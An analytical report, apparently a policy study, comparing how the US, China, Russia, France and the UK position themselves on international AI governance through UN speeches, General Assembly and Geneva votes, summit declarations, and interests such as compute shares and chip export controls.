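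Many governments find this persuasive, for good reason. Most countries have no frontier developer and would have to live with rules made by others. The Chinese proposal would at least let them take part in the discussions. Fu asked for more representation for developing countries, and he named the UN as the main channel because it is the most universal organisation. American offers to share the benefits of AI do not answer this point, because they give the countries that receive the technology no vote on how it is designed.

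In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai, three days after the Trump administration published its own plan for winning the AI race. The Chinese plan turned the general language of 2023 into areas of work, such as computing infrastructure, shared data, technical standards, open-source development, training for poorer countries and systems for testing risks. China also backed the two UN bodies on AI that the General Assembly created the following month. At the Council that September, vice-minister Ma Zhaoxu called for international consensus and for guiding AI towards inclusiveness.

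By September 2026 Fu was saying more about the dangers of AI. He distinguished risks that arise within AI systems from risks that follow from their use, and asked for regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with both, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He wanted governments to stop terrorists and criminal gangs from misusing AI. He asked for caution in military uses, opposed indiscriminate attacks and wanted humans always to make the final decision. He also defended each country's right to choose its own AI products and services, and hoped for a global framework with broad consensus soon.

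It is much less clear what the framework would oblige China itself to do. Fu proposed risk assessment and testing in 2024, but he did not offer to let foreigners test Chinese models, and the emphasis on sovereignty suggests that Beijing would resist such testing. Chinese officials want every government to have a say in global rules, but an agreement could easily provide that without giving outsiders a say over what happens in a Chinese laboratory.

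China's preferred venue has also shifted a little. In 2023 it wanted to discuss a new institution within the UN. In 2026 Fu invited more states to join WAICO, the organisation China had sponsored in Shanghai, and described it as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI, but he still called the UN the main channel. Beijing does not treat the two as rivals, although it has far more influence over WAICO.

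### Russia

Russia has questioned at several meetings whether the Council should discuss AI. In July 2023 its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, argued that AI first needed a scientific discussion among experts, which was already under way elsewhere and might take several years.

Vassily Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador to the UN, gave the fullest version of its position in December 2024. He argued that AI is a global subject, so the discussion should not be confined to the Security Council's fifteen members. He said world leaders had just agreed at the UN's Summit of the Future on how the organisation would handle AI, and had given the Council no part in it. Military AI already had specialised forums, he said, above all the group of governmental experts in Geneva that discusses autonomous weapons. He was also willing for the UN Disarmament Commission to discuss it, provided this did not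 duplicate work in the other forums.

The argument is odd coming from a country that has a veto in the Council but not in the General Assembly. But a veto cannot keep a subject off the Council's agenda, and whoever presides chooses the theme and writes the paper that introduces it. Nebenzia began by mocking the American paper. He told the Council it was meant to design a world system for governing AI while making sure that some industries and states stayed outside it. The Geneva group works by consensus, so Russia can hold up both discussion and agreement there. Nebenzia noted that the group had not yet agreed even on basic terms, and he thought it premature to discuss rules of responsible behaviour for weapons that use AI. In practice, Russia was sending the subject to a forum where it expected progress to be slow and did not want it to be faster.

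But Nebenzia had a real grievance. The United States had persuaded the General Assembly to call for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. On 11 December, eight days before the meeting, Washington blacklisted four more Russian technology companies. One of them, NtechLab, makes facial recognition software, and Nebenzia recalled that its team had beaten Google's in an American university's competition. He added older examples from trade and climate policy, where in his view Washington had helped to write the rules and then ignored them. The United States had other reasons for the sanctions, given Russia's war in Ukraine, and police commonly use facial recognition for surveillance. Still, a government under American sanctions will naturally ask who would enforce an AI rule and against whom.

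He proposed universal agreements in which states take the lead and negotiate as equals, and he accepted a coordinating role for the UN as a counterweight to coalitions that leave Russia out. He argued that AI systems should be open and understandable and respect each country's history and traditions. He also promised technical help to developing countries and announced a network of AI associations from the BRICS group, which includes Russia, China, India and other large non-Western economies.

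Russia's themes have changed little since then. According to the United Nations, the Russian representative warned in September 2025 that rich countries would gain most of AI's economic value, which could deepen the digital divide and lead to new conflicts. 尚 and 谭 reported that a year later another Russian diplomat called for national control over AI and for an inclusive, intergovernmental dialogue based on consensus.

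Russia wants the process to be "intergovernmental", with governments doing the negotiating. France and many other states want companies, scientists and civil society in the discussion, and in September 2026 three company heads addressed the Council. A reasonable argument for Russia's position is that nobody elected the companies and most of the important ones are American. But most of what governments know about frontier models comes from the companies, and a negotiation without the companies might produce rules that nobody knows how to apply.

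Consensus has a similar drawback. It protects small countries from having rules forced on them, but it also lets Russia, or any other participant, block an agreement without the embarrassment of casting a veto.

### France

France has become more supportive of a stronger role for the UN as the United States has become less so. In December 2024 France's representative, Jay Dharmadhikari, called for inclusive international governance of AI, involving companies, researchers and civil society as well as states. His main worry was that rival groups of countries would write competing sets of rules. He presented France's upcoming AI summit in Paris as a step towards a common framework.

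He asked only that the Council consider AI in its existing work, such as peacekeeping, and perhaps use it to monitor whether states were obeying sanctions. He treated AI as a tool for the Council and as something that worsens familiar threats, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. Blinken's speech the same day was considerably bolder.

The following September, France's delegate again spoke of using AI for peace and the common good, and pointed to the Global Partnership on AI, which France had launched with Canada. In December 2025 France joined Slovenia, Denmark and Greece in a statement on AI and international security. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* shows that no other permanent member joined, not even Britain, which had called the Council's first meeting on the subject.

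France used its presidency of the Security Council in September 2026 to call the first Council meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. Foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot told members that AI's capabilities should develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. According to 尚 and 谭, he wanted common rules within the UN and a global mechanism for AI governance.

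The Chinese report of Barrot's remarks says he asked for stronger *baozhang jiandu*, the standard Chinese term for the safeguards that the International Atomic Energy Agency applies to nuclear material, though a translator may have chosen it for a looser French expression. The difference matters because an AI inspectorate would be a much bigger request than a set of principles. The rest of his reported remarks don't make clear who would do the checking or what access they would have.

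France bases its case for involving the Security Council on what AI lets people do, which can add to dangers the Council already handles. The Council adopted Resolution 1540, on keeping weapons of mass destruction from private groups, before terrorists had used a nuclear weapon. Similarly, France needs to show only that particular AI capabilities would threaten peace in the wrong hands, not that AI as such does.

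Loss of control fits the Council's powers less well, because they are aimed mainly at the conduct of states and armed groups, and an AI system that escapes its developer is neither. France could reply that states are responsible for supervising dangerous activity on their territory. But most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so a resolution with any effect would have to constrain at least one country that can veto it. France may achieve more by keeping the subject on the agenda, which no member can veto.

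### The United Kingdom

At the first Council meeting on AI in July 2023, Cleverly set out four principles, saying that AI should be open, responsible, secure and resilient. Britain was already planning a larger meeting, a summit on the safety of frontier AI, which it hosted at Bletchley Park that November. The United States, China and other governments agreed there that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Few other governments could have got American and Chinese ministers to agree on a statement about AI that year, and Britain's claim to a special role still rests largely on that achievement.

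By December 2024 Britain was putting less emphasis on safety. James Kariuki, the British delegate, mentioned that AI could escalate conflicts and cause harm, then turned quickly to how it could help peacekeeping, human rights and medicine. He described £58 million of British funding for research on responsible AI in six African countries. He praised the summits that had grown out of Bletchley but did not ask for new rules on frontier models.

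In September 2025 David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, returned to the dangers of AI. He warned that superintelligence was on the horizon, by which he meant AI able to operate, coordinate and act on people's behalf. The dangers he listed in the UK government's *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* were hostile groups gaining access to new chemical and biological weapons, disinformation, miscalculation and unintended escalation. His remedy was "resilience", much of which Britain could build at home or with allies, without asking the United States or China to accept any limits.

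Over the following year British ministers began to ask for limits more openly. In July 2026 Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, prepared to call for international guardrails and to describe AI as the greatest security challenge of the next decade, according to The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026). By September Andy Burnham had become prime minister, with Ed Miliband as foreign secretary. Miliband told the Council that AI developers had admitted they could not be left to prevent disaster alone, and that governments should listen to them. He wanted a single set of global standards and planned to pursue it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Borenstein and Peltz summed up the American response at the same meeting as "don't do it".

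Miliband also argued on economic grounds that countries would get AI's full benefits only with proper regulation. He asked for companies to be more transparent and for governments to be better prepared for accidents. Kratsios thinks regulation slows the technology down, while Miliband thinks people will hold back from using systems they have no reason to trust. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger will depend on the rule. For example, a ban on releasing models without months of tests would burden developers far more than a duty to report serious incidents.

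On 30 November Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, would include disclosure of risks and independent checks. He feared that AI might be close to a tipping point where it could improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office published the appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026).

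A parliamentary committee had called for a dedicated British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). This order makes some sense, because a medium-sized country that regulates alone may lose developers to its neighbours. But it also weakens Burnham's position, because Britain would be asking others to accept independent checks that its own law does not yet require. Britain has also just deepened its defence ties on AI with the government most opposed to global rules.

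### Where the positions meet

Guterres gave the permanent members specific proposals to respond to in the debate of 24 November. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked states for common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of evaluating and verifying its risks. He also asked them to work towards a multilateral framework for managing those risks, with credible and independent oversight. He added that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility.

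France and Britain could accept most of this, judging by their earlier speeches. China could accept the multilateral framework but has been vague about independent oversight. Russia would want each state to oversee its own systems. The United States has rejected the kind of structure Guterres wants.

The United States is less isolated than that ranking suggests, because Russia agrees with it on the point that matters most to it. Both want control to stay with individual states, and neither would welcome an international inspector. The United States, which leads in AI, distrusts a global body because it might slow American progress, while Russia fears that the United States would run such a body. The two could vote together against an AI agency and then disagree about what to create instead, since Russia would like a universal agreement, reached by consensus, that also restrained the United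 States.

France and China agree that states should write common rules at the UN. France's main concern is what frontier models might enable people to do. China gives equal weight to who can obtain the technology, so a joint text would probably have to address chip exports. France would then be criticizing the United States, its most powerful ally, in a document about safety.

Britain and Russia use almost the same words about humans keeping control of AI. Burnham wants countries to agree on how to do this and allow independent checks, while Russia wants each country to decide for itself. Both could support a declaration that humans must stay in control, provided it didn't specify how compliance would be checked.

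The United States and China have already agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2024, Blinken and Fu each told the Council that their presidents had affirmed this. The commitment is narrow, has no provision for inspections, and didn't require either government to give up anything it was known to want, but it is one of the few commitments on AI that both governments reported to the Council in the same terms.

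The positions below are those of late 2026, except where the table gives another year.

| Permanent member | Does AI need international rules? | Who should write them? | Should they bind states and include checks? | Unexpected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No new global structure, though Trump accepts some guardrails | Each state for itself, with room for deals between governments | No central control; Trump offered in 2025 to help verify the ban on biological weapons | With Russia, that control belongs to individual states |
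| China | Yes, a framework with broad consensus and equal access | All states, with the UN as the main channel | Wants a common framework but has not offered outside inspection | With France, that states should write common rules at the UN |
| Russia | Universal agreements, but rules for AI weapons were "premature" in 2024 | Governments only, by consensus, and not in the Security Council | Each state decides on its own controls | With Britain, that humans must keep control of AI |
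| France | Yes, so that safety keeps pace with capability | States within the UN, with a part for the Security Council | Wants stronger oversight and a global mechanism, but has left the legal form open | With the United States of 2024, that the Council should help to set norms |
| United Kingdom | Yes, a single set of global standards | States together, starting with the G20 in 2027 | Principles first, with independent checks | With China, in seeking global rules partly through a forum outside the UN |

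## How have they voted, and what have they signed?

The permanent members have agreed on texts about AI more often than their speeches suggest. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted one resolution drafted by the United States and another drafted by China, and each country supported the other's. That agreement covered only civilian AI and lasted little more than a year.

UN members vote on many draft resolutions twice, first in a committee on which all 193 sit and then, a few weeks later, in the full General Assembly. The committee is either the First, which handles disarmament, or the Second, which handles economic questions. The count changes between the two votes, often because a delegation missed one of them. A 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons got 156 votes in committee, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025), and 164 in the full Assembly.

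If nobody asks for a vote, the Assembly adopts a text by consensus and no delegation has to state its position. When there is a vote, the UN's press summaries usually list only the states that voted no or abstained. A country not listed probably voted yes, but its delegate may have been absent.

### Agreement without a vote

The American resolution, 78/265, was the first the Assembly adopted on AI. China News Service reported that it passed by consensus on 21 March 2024. China was among its more than 120 co-sponsors. The Assembly asked states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. It also urged governments and companies to develop ways of regulating AI, according to eTrade for all's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

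China's resolution, 78/311, followed that July and was about helping poorer countries build their AI skills and infrastructure. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reported that Fu Cong, China's ambassador, presented it as a response to the widening gap between rich and poor countries. He also attacked planned American limits on investment in Chinese AI. The two governments could agree on a text during that dispute because neither resolution required them to act on chips or money.

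Resolution 79/325, which set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, also passed without a vote, in August 2025. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus as a strong signal, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. That same morning, the United States requested a recorded vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, but it chose not to do the same with the AI resolution.

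Four weeks later Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected central control of AI by international bodies. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July, had already criticized many international efforts for promoting "burdensome regulations", as CSIS noted. So the August consensus included at least one government whose stated policy was hostile to the general idea of international AI governance.

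In February 2026, the General Assembly voted on appointing the Panel's forty members. The United States insisted on a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The appointments passed by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting no, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Republic reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. No other permanent member of the Security Council voted no or abstained. Britain asked the new members to publish their working procedures, and China asked them to make help for developing countries a core issue.

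The two abstentions came from Tunisia and Ukraine. Ukraine supported the Panel and had joined a European statement welcoming it, but abstained because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated.

### Russia forces a vote

In November 2026 Russia brought the Second Committee a draft that expressed support for the same two bodies. It affirmed the UN's central role in discussing AI and stressed technology transfer and digital sovereignty, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which drew on a UN press release, gives 47 abstentions, while RAPSI gives 42. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

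This time many other governments joined the United States in opposing Russia's text. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, including France, said the text tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks there had properly begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure. Britain pointed out that a divided vote meant there was no consensus. Several of these governments had defended the Panel against the United States nine months earlier. Some of them opposed Russia's text partly to protect the arrangements they already had, so voting against it did not necessarily mean opposing AI governance.

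Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, gave a different explanation in Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). He said the supporters were countries that did not want "a handful of states and corporations" to dictate their digital future. His explanation is partly supported, since Cuba made a similar point in the debate and a draft needs more than Russia's friends to reach 79 votes. But even Mexico, which voted in favour, asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies.

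Russia also pressed ahead with the vote over the objections of 57 states, even though its diplomats ask for dialogue on AI to proceed by consensus. Chumakov said that Moscow had not set out to split the consensus and had removed the most disputed passages during the negotiations. Russia could still have withdrawn the draft when those changes failed to win consensus.

### Military AI

Votes on military AI divide the permanent members along different lines. The Netherlands and South Korea proposed the first resolution on the subject, 79/239, in 2024. It encouraged states to share good practice and asked the Secretary-General to collect their views. The First Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with only Russia and North Korea against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The full Assembly adopted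 it that December.

A year later, in late 2025, the United States joined Russia in voting against the follow-up resolution, which arranged informal meetings in Geneva for states to discuss the Secretary-General's report. It passed by 167 to 5 (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). China, France and Britain neither opposed it nor abstained. The resolution asked only for a few informal meetings, so the United States was probably objecting to the process itself. Under Biden, it had promoted its own guidelines for military AI and had not opposed the 2024 text.

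On the same day, the Assembly adopted a resolution demanding that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. Mexico led the resolution, according to Transcend's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Britain and France voted against it. China was the only permanent member of the Security Council that did not.

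The resolution goes further than the earlier promises that votes against it seem to contradict. France, Britain and the United States jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese presidents affirmed much the same thing to each other in 2024. Those promises cover the decision to launch, so a government could keep them and still automate much of the system that informs the decision, such as sorting sensor data or routing messages. The resolution covers the whole system. It also applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and nuclear powers often vote against texts that hold them to abolition. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but relies on American ones, abstained and cited the balance between opportunity and risk.

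The four votes are understandable for these reasons, but they still don't look good, because the governments that have most explicitly promised human control declined to let other countries hold them to a broader version of it.

### Autonomous weapons at the General Assembly

Autonomous weapons systems select and attack targets without a human stepping in. The General Assembly has voted on them every year since 2023. Computer Weekly reported that in the 2023 committee vote, Russia was one of five states that voted no, China abstained, and the United States did neither. India also voted no.

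By late 2025 the United States had moved to opposing the resolution on autonomous weapons. It passed 164 to 6, with Russia also against and China again abstaining. India was no longer among the opponents or abstainers. The text fell far short of a ban, calling on states to finish the draft elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". The October 2026 resolution got 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, so support has stayed broad but hardly grown.

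China has been less consistent. It abstained in 2023 and 2025 but neither opposed nor abstained in 2024. That year, Fu said that China took an active part in the talks on autonomous weapons and could support an Assembly resolution on military AI. China did not oppose the general resolutions on military AI, so its hesitation seems confined to autonomous weapons, which its own forces might want.

### How two countries can stop a treaty in Geneva

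The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its rules are set out in separate protocols, and a party can accept or refuse each one. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council are among its 128 parties, so it is one of the few forums where a rule on AI weapons could apply to all of them.

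The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection defeats a proposal. A group of governmental experts, which is open to all the parties and follows the same rule, does most of the preparatory work. An objector can therefore block a proposal in the expert group or when the parties meet. The parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), Human Rights Watch blames the slow progress on the consensus rule and says India, Israel, Russia and the United States have taken advantage of it.

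In 2023 the parties told the experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026. They deliberately chose the word "instrument", which can mean a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the experts would meet for only ten days a year. The experts still produced a working text and adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). By then more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text, by Stop Killer Robots' count (2026).

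At the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

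On 21 November the parties gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

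The new mandate is a small advance because it lets the experts draft the agreement itself, where before they could only list its elements. But the same governments can make the same objection in 2028, and they will have lost nothing by two more years of drafting. Meanwhile armies will keep buying the weapons, and each purchase gives another defence ministry a reason to resist a ban.

It is also hard to say who stopped the treaty. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the outcome to Russia, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) names both Russia and the United States. Both countries opposed a treaty mandate, and either objection would have been enough to block it. Without a recorded vote, a third government that disliked the proposal could have kept quiet and let those two take the blame.

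Russia and the United States were among the six opponents in the 2025 General Assembly vote, which they lost 164 to 6. In Geneva, opposition from the same two countries was enough to block agreement.

### Declarations at the AI summits

Governments have also signed non-binding statements at a series of summits outside the UN. The G20's AI principles of 2019, which the first Trump administration welcomed, predate these summits and are the oldest text on AI that all five permanent members of the Security Council have endorsed.

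At Bletchley in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The signatories included every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which did not take part. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a broader statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. China and France signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. British officials complained that the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The American objection was closer to the opposite, since Vice-President JD Vance warned at the summit against excessive regulation.

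A year later the United States signed in New Delhi, along with China. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) puts the number of signatories at 86 countries and two international organisations. The United States voted against the Scientific Panel in the same month, so its signature is little evidence that it had come to support global governance. The New Delhi statement contains no concrete commitments and describes voluntary, industry-led measures favourably, so the United States could sign it without changing anything it was doing.

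At the summits on military AI, by contrast, the United States and China, the countries with the most to restrain, stopped endorsing the texts as they became more specific. Both endorsed the first call for responsible use, at The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries backed a more detailed blueprint, including the United States, Britain and France, but China declined. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the roughly 85 governments present signed a set of principles, including Britain and France but not the United States or China. Russia joined none of the three agreements.

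### The European convention

The only treaty among these texts is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. Countries outside Europe can join it. It opened for signature in September 2024, and ten parties signed on the first day, including Britain, the United States and the European Union, whose participation would cover France. China and Russia did not sign. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine.

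The convention commits states to keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its obligations apply most directly to public authorities. Each party has some freedom to choose how it deals with private companies, which build nearly all frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It has no inspectors, and the parties report to a conference made up of the parties themselves.

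The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. The United States signed it in the last months of the Biden administration, and it would be strange for the present government to ratify it.

### Where votes and speeches part

The table gives recorded votes in the order for, against and abstaining. Where the only result is from a committee, it says so.

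| Text and date | Result | Where the permanent members stood | What it asks or does | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU signed | All but Russia signed | Recognises serious risks from frontier AI | No |
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Consensus | US-led; China co-sponsored | Calls for safe AI that respects human rights | No |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | Consensus | China-led, with US support | Encourages help for poorer countries | No |
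| Council of Europe convention, open since September 2024 | Ten signed on the first day | UK and US signed, as did the EU; China and Russia did not | Protects human rights; excludes defence | Only on those that ratify, once in force |
| Resolution 79/239 on military AI, December 2024 | 165–2–6 in committee | Russia against | Asks for a report on states' views | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries signed | China and France signed; Russia, UK and US did not | Supports inclusive and sustainable AI | No |
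| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Consensus | US rejected the bodies later | Creates the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | On the UN's own organisation |
| Military AI, late 2025 | 167–5–5 | Russia and US against | Arranges informal talks in Geneva | No |
| AI in nuclear command, late 2025 | 118–9–44 | France, Russia, UK and US against | Demands human control of the whole system | No |
| Autonomous weapons, late 2025 | 164–6–7 | Russia and US against; China abstained | Urges progress towards negotiations | No |
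| A Coruña principles, February 2026 | 35 countries signed | France and UK signed; China, Russia and US did not | Sets out responsible military use | No |
| Scientific Panel members, February 2026 | 117–2–2 | US against | Appoints forty experts | On the UN's own organisation |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries signed | China and US both signed | Supports secure and trustworthy AI | No |
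| Weapons review conference, November 2026 | Consensus | Russia and US had opposed a treaty mandate | Gives experts two years to draft | Undecided |
| Russia's draft, November 2026 | 79–57 in committee | Russia-led; UK, US and EU objected | Supports the UN bodies and technology transfer | No |

Russia's record is the hardest to reconcile with its speeches. Russian diplomats say that humans must keep control of AI, but Russia has voted against every resolution in the table on military AI. They also say that Geneva is the right place to discuss AI weapons, but Russia opposed negotiating a treaty there.

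China says humans should always make the final decision in military uses of AI, yet it has not joined the last two declarations on military AI and abstained from votes on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2025. Its votes on civilian AI closely match its speeches. This consistency was easy because those resolutions promise help to developing countries and require no laboratory inspections.

Since September 2025, the United States has voted in line with its speeches. Its position changed more between the Biden and Trump administrations. It backed the military AI blueprint in Seoul, then declined to sign the next text seventeen months later. A future president could reverse that just as quickly, so it is risky to rely on a signature alone.

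Some American "no" votes are also weak evidence of US views on AI, because the United States votes against so much at the UN that it may be objecting partly to the UN itself. In the November session that divided over Russia's draft, it was one of three countries to oppose a resolution on sand and dust storms, because the text mentioned meetings held in Tehran. Still, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) correctly notes that the two countries' opposition on military AI stands out against the overwhelming majority.

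Yes votes are also hard to interpret. Most of the 164 states that supported the autonomous weapons resolution have no prospect of building frontier AI or large fleets of such weapons, so a limit would barely restrict them and might protect them. Their votes are good evidence that they want rules, but much weaker evidence of what they would give up to get them or whether they would admit an inspector.

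## Which interests and beliefs drive them apart?

The permanent members of the UN Security Council disagree partly because the same rule on AI would burden some of them far more than others. American limits on chip sales, competition for the support of developing countries, beliefs about what states should control, and domestic politics also contribute. Each of these factors explains some of the speeches and votes but does not easily explain others.

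### Unequal capability

In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15%, and all other countries had 10%, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026). Britain, France and Russia are in that 10%. The gap in models was smaller. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13.

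The compute figures are rough. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same American and Chinese shares for March 2025, but its data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so one newly discovered system could shift the shares. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, used customs records instead and estimated in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), also from Epoch AI. China's share is therefore somewhere between 5 and 15%, depending on what one counts, and the American lead is large on every measure.

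A limit on the size of training runs would stop the United States from building everything it could, but it would also keep China in second place. A duty to share models or chips would require the United States to give up the most. Inspectors of large data centres would spend most of their time in the United States, where most of those centres are. The United States therefore has reason to dislike a global body, and China has reason to ask for access before it accepts limits.

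A country's AI capability is a poor guide to whether its government wants international rules. Britain, France and Russia all have little compute, yet Britain wants independent checks, France wants a global mechanism, and Russia wants each state to supervise itself. A country can also favour international control because it is ahead, as the United States did when it proposed the Baruch Plan. A lead affects which terms a government will accept more than whether it wants an agreement.

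### Export controls and distrust

In 2019 the United States stopped the Dutch company ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. It banned exports of Nvidia's best AI chips in October 2022 and extended the limits on chipmaking machines a year later, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese manufacturers cannot yet replace the lost supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

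When the same government imposes these controls and proposes safety limits, Chinese officials can easily suspect that both serve the same purpose. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong quoted by Asia Times, predicted that the September 2026 talks between Trump and Xi would produce only "toothless risk management clauses" because Washington would not compromise on access to technology. Chen doesn't speak for Beijing, but Fu Cong has made much the same complaint at the UN.

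American officials have their own reasons for distrust. They suspect Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the administration was finding evidence of it. They also complain about chip smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's compute. If that is roughly right, the Chinese government has a particular reason to keep inspectors out of its data centres, since anyone counting the chips would also want to know how they got there.

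On 16 November 2026, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department again tightened its export controls on advanced AI chips. The new rule restricts exports to data centres that supply "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies from countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia (ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026)). Before that, Chinese customers could generally rent American chips as long as the chips stayed outside China, according to Epoch AI's study of smuggling.

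But the controls did not prevent earlier agreements. China signed the Bletchley Declaration only weeks after the restrictions of October 2023, and co-sponsored the American resolution at the General Assembly the following March. Washington has also applied the controls inconsistently, with the same administration closing one route to American chips while widening another. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November 2026 that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, had pressed his staff to approve sales of a powerful Nvidia chip to China more quickly.

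Governments can easily put aside their distrust to sign a declaration that doesn't require them to give anything up. Distrust would matter far more in an agreement that required each side to give up a capability and rely on the other to do the same.

### The contest for developing countries

The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the first session of the Global Dialogue in July 2026. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, computing and infrastructure, while most other groups put safety first (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). This priority makes sense for a government without large data centres, because a limit on frontier training would neither restrict it nor help it train engineers. The Scientific Panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the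 global South, that take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

The two leading powers are competing to supply these countries. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) describes a programme Trump created in July 2025 to export complete packages of American AI technology. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, American officials promoted those exports and rejected global governance in favour of what the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) calls "real AI sovereignty". China's strongest selling point is its freely downloadable open-weight models. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a difficult choice for other countries between those models and proprietary American systems.

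It matters to a cautious buyer that an American company, or its government, can cut off access to a model that runs in the company's own cloud, while a Chinese company cannot take back a model that a foreign ministry has already downloaded. In the summer of 2026 the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Many members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, then wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to frontier models, according to participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised.

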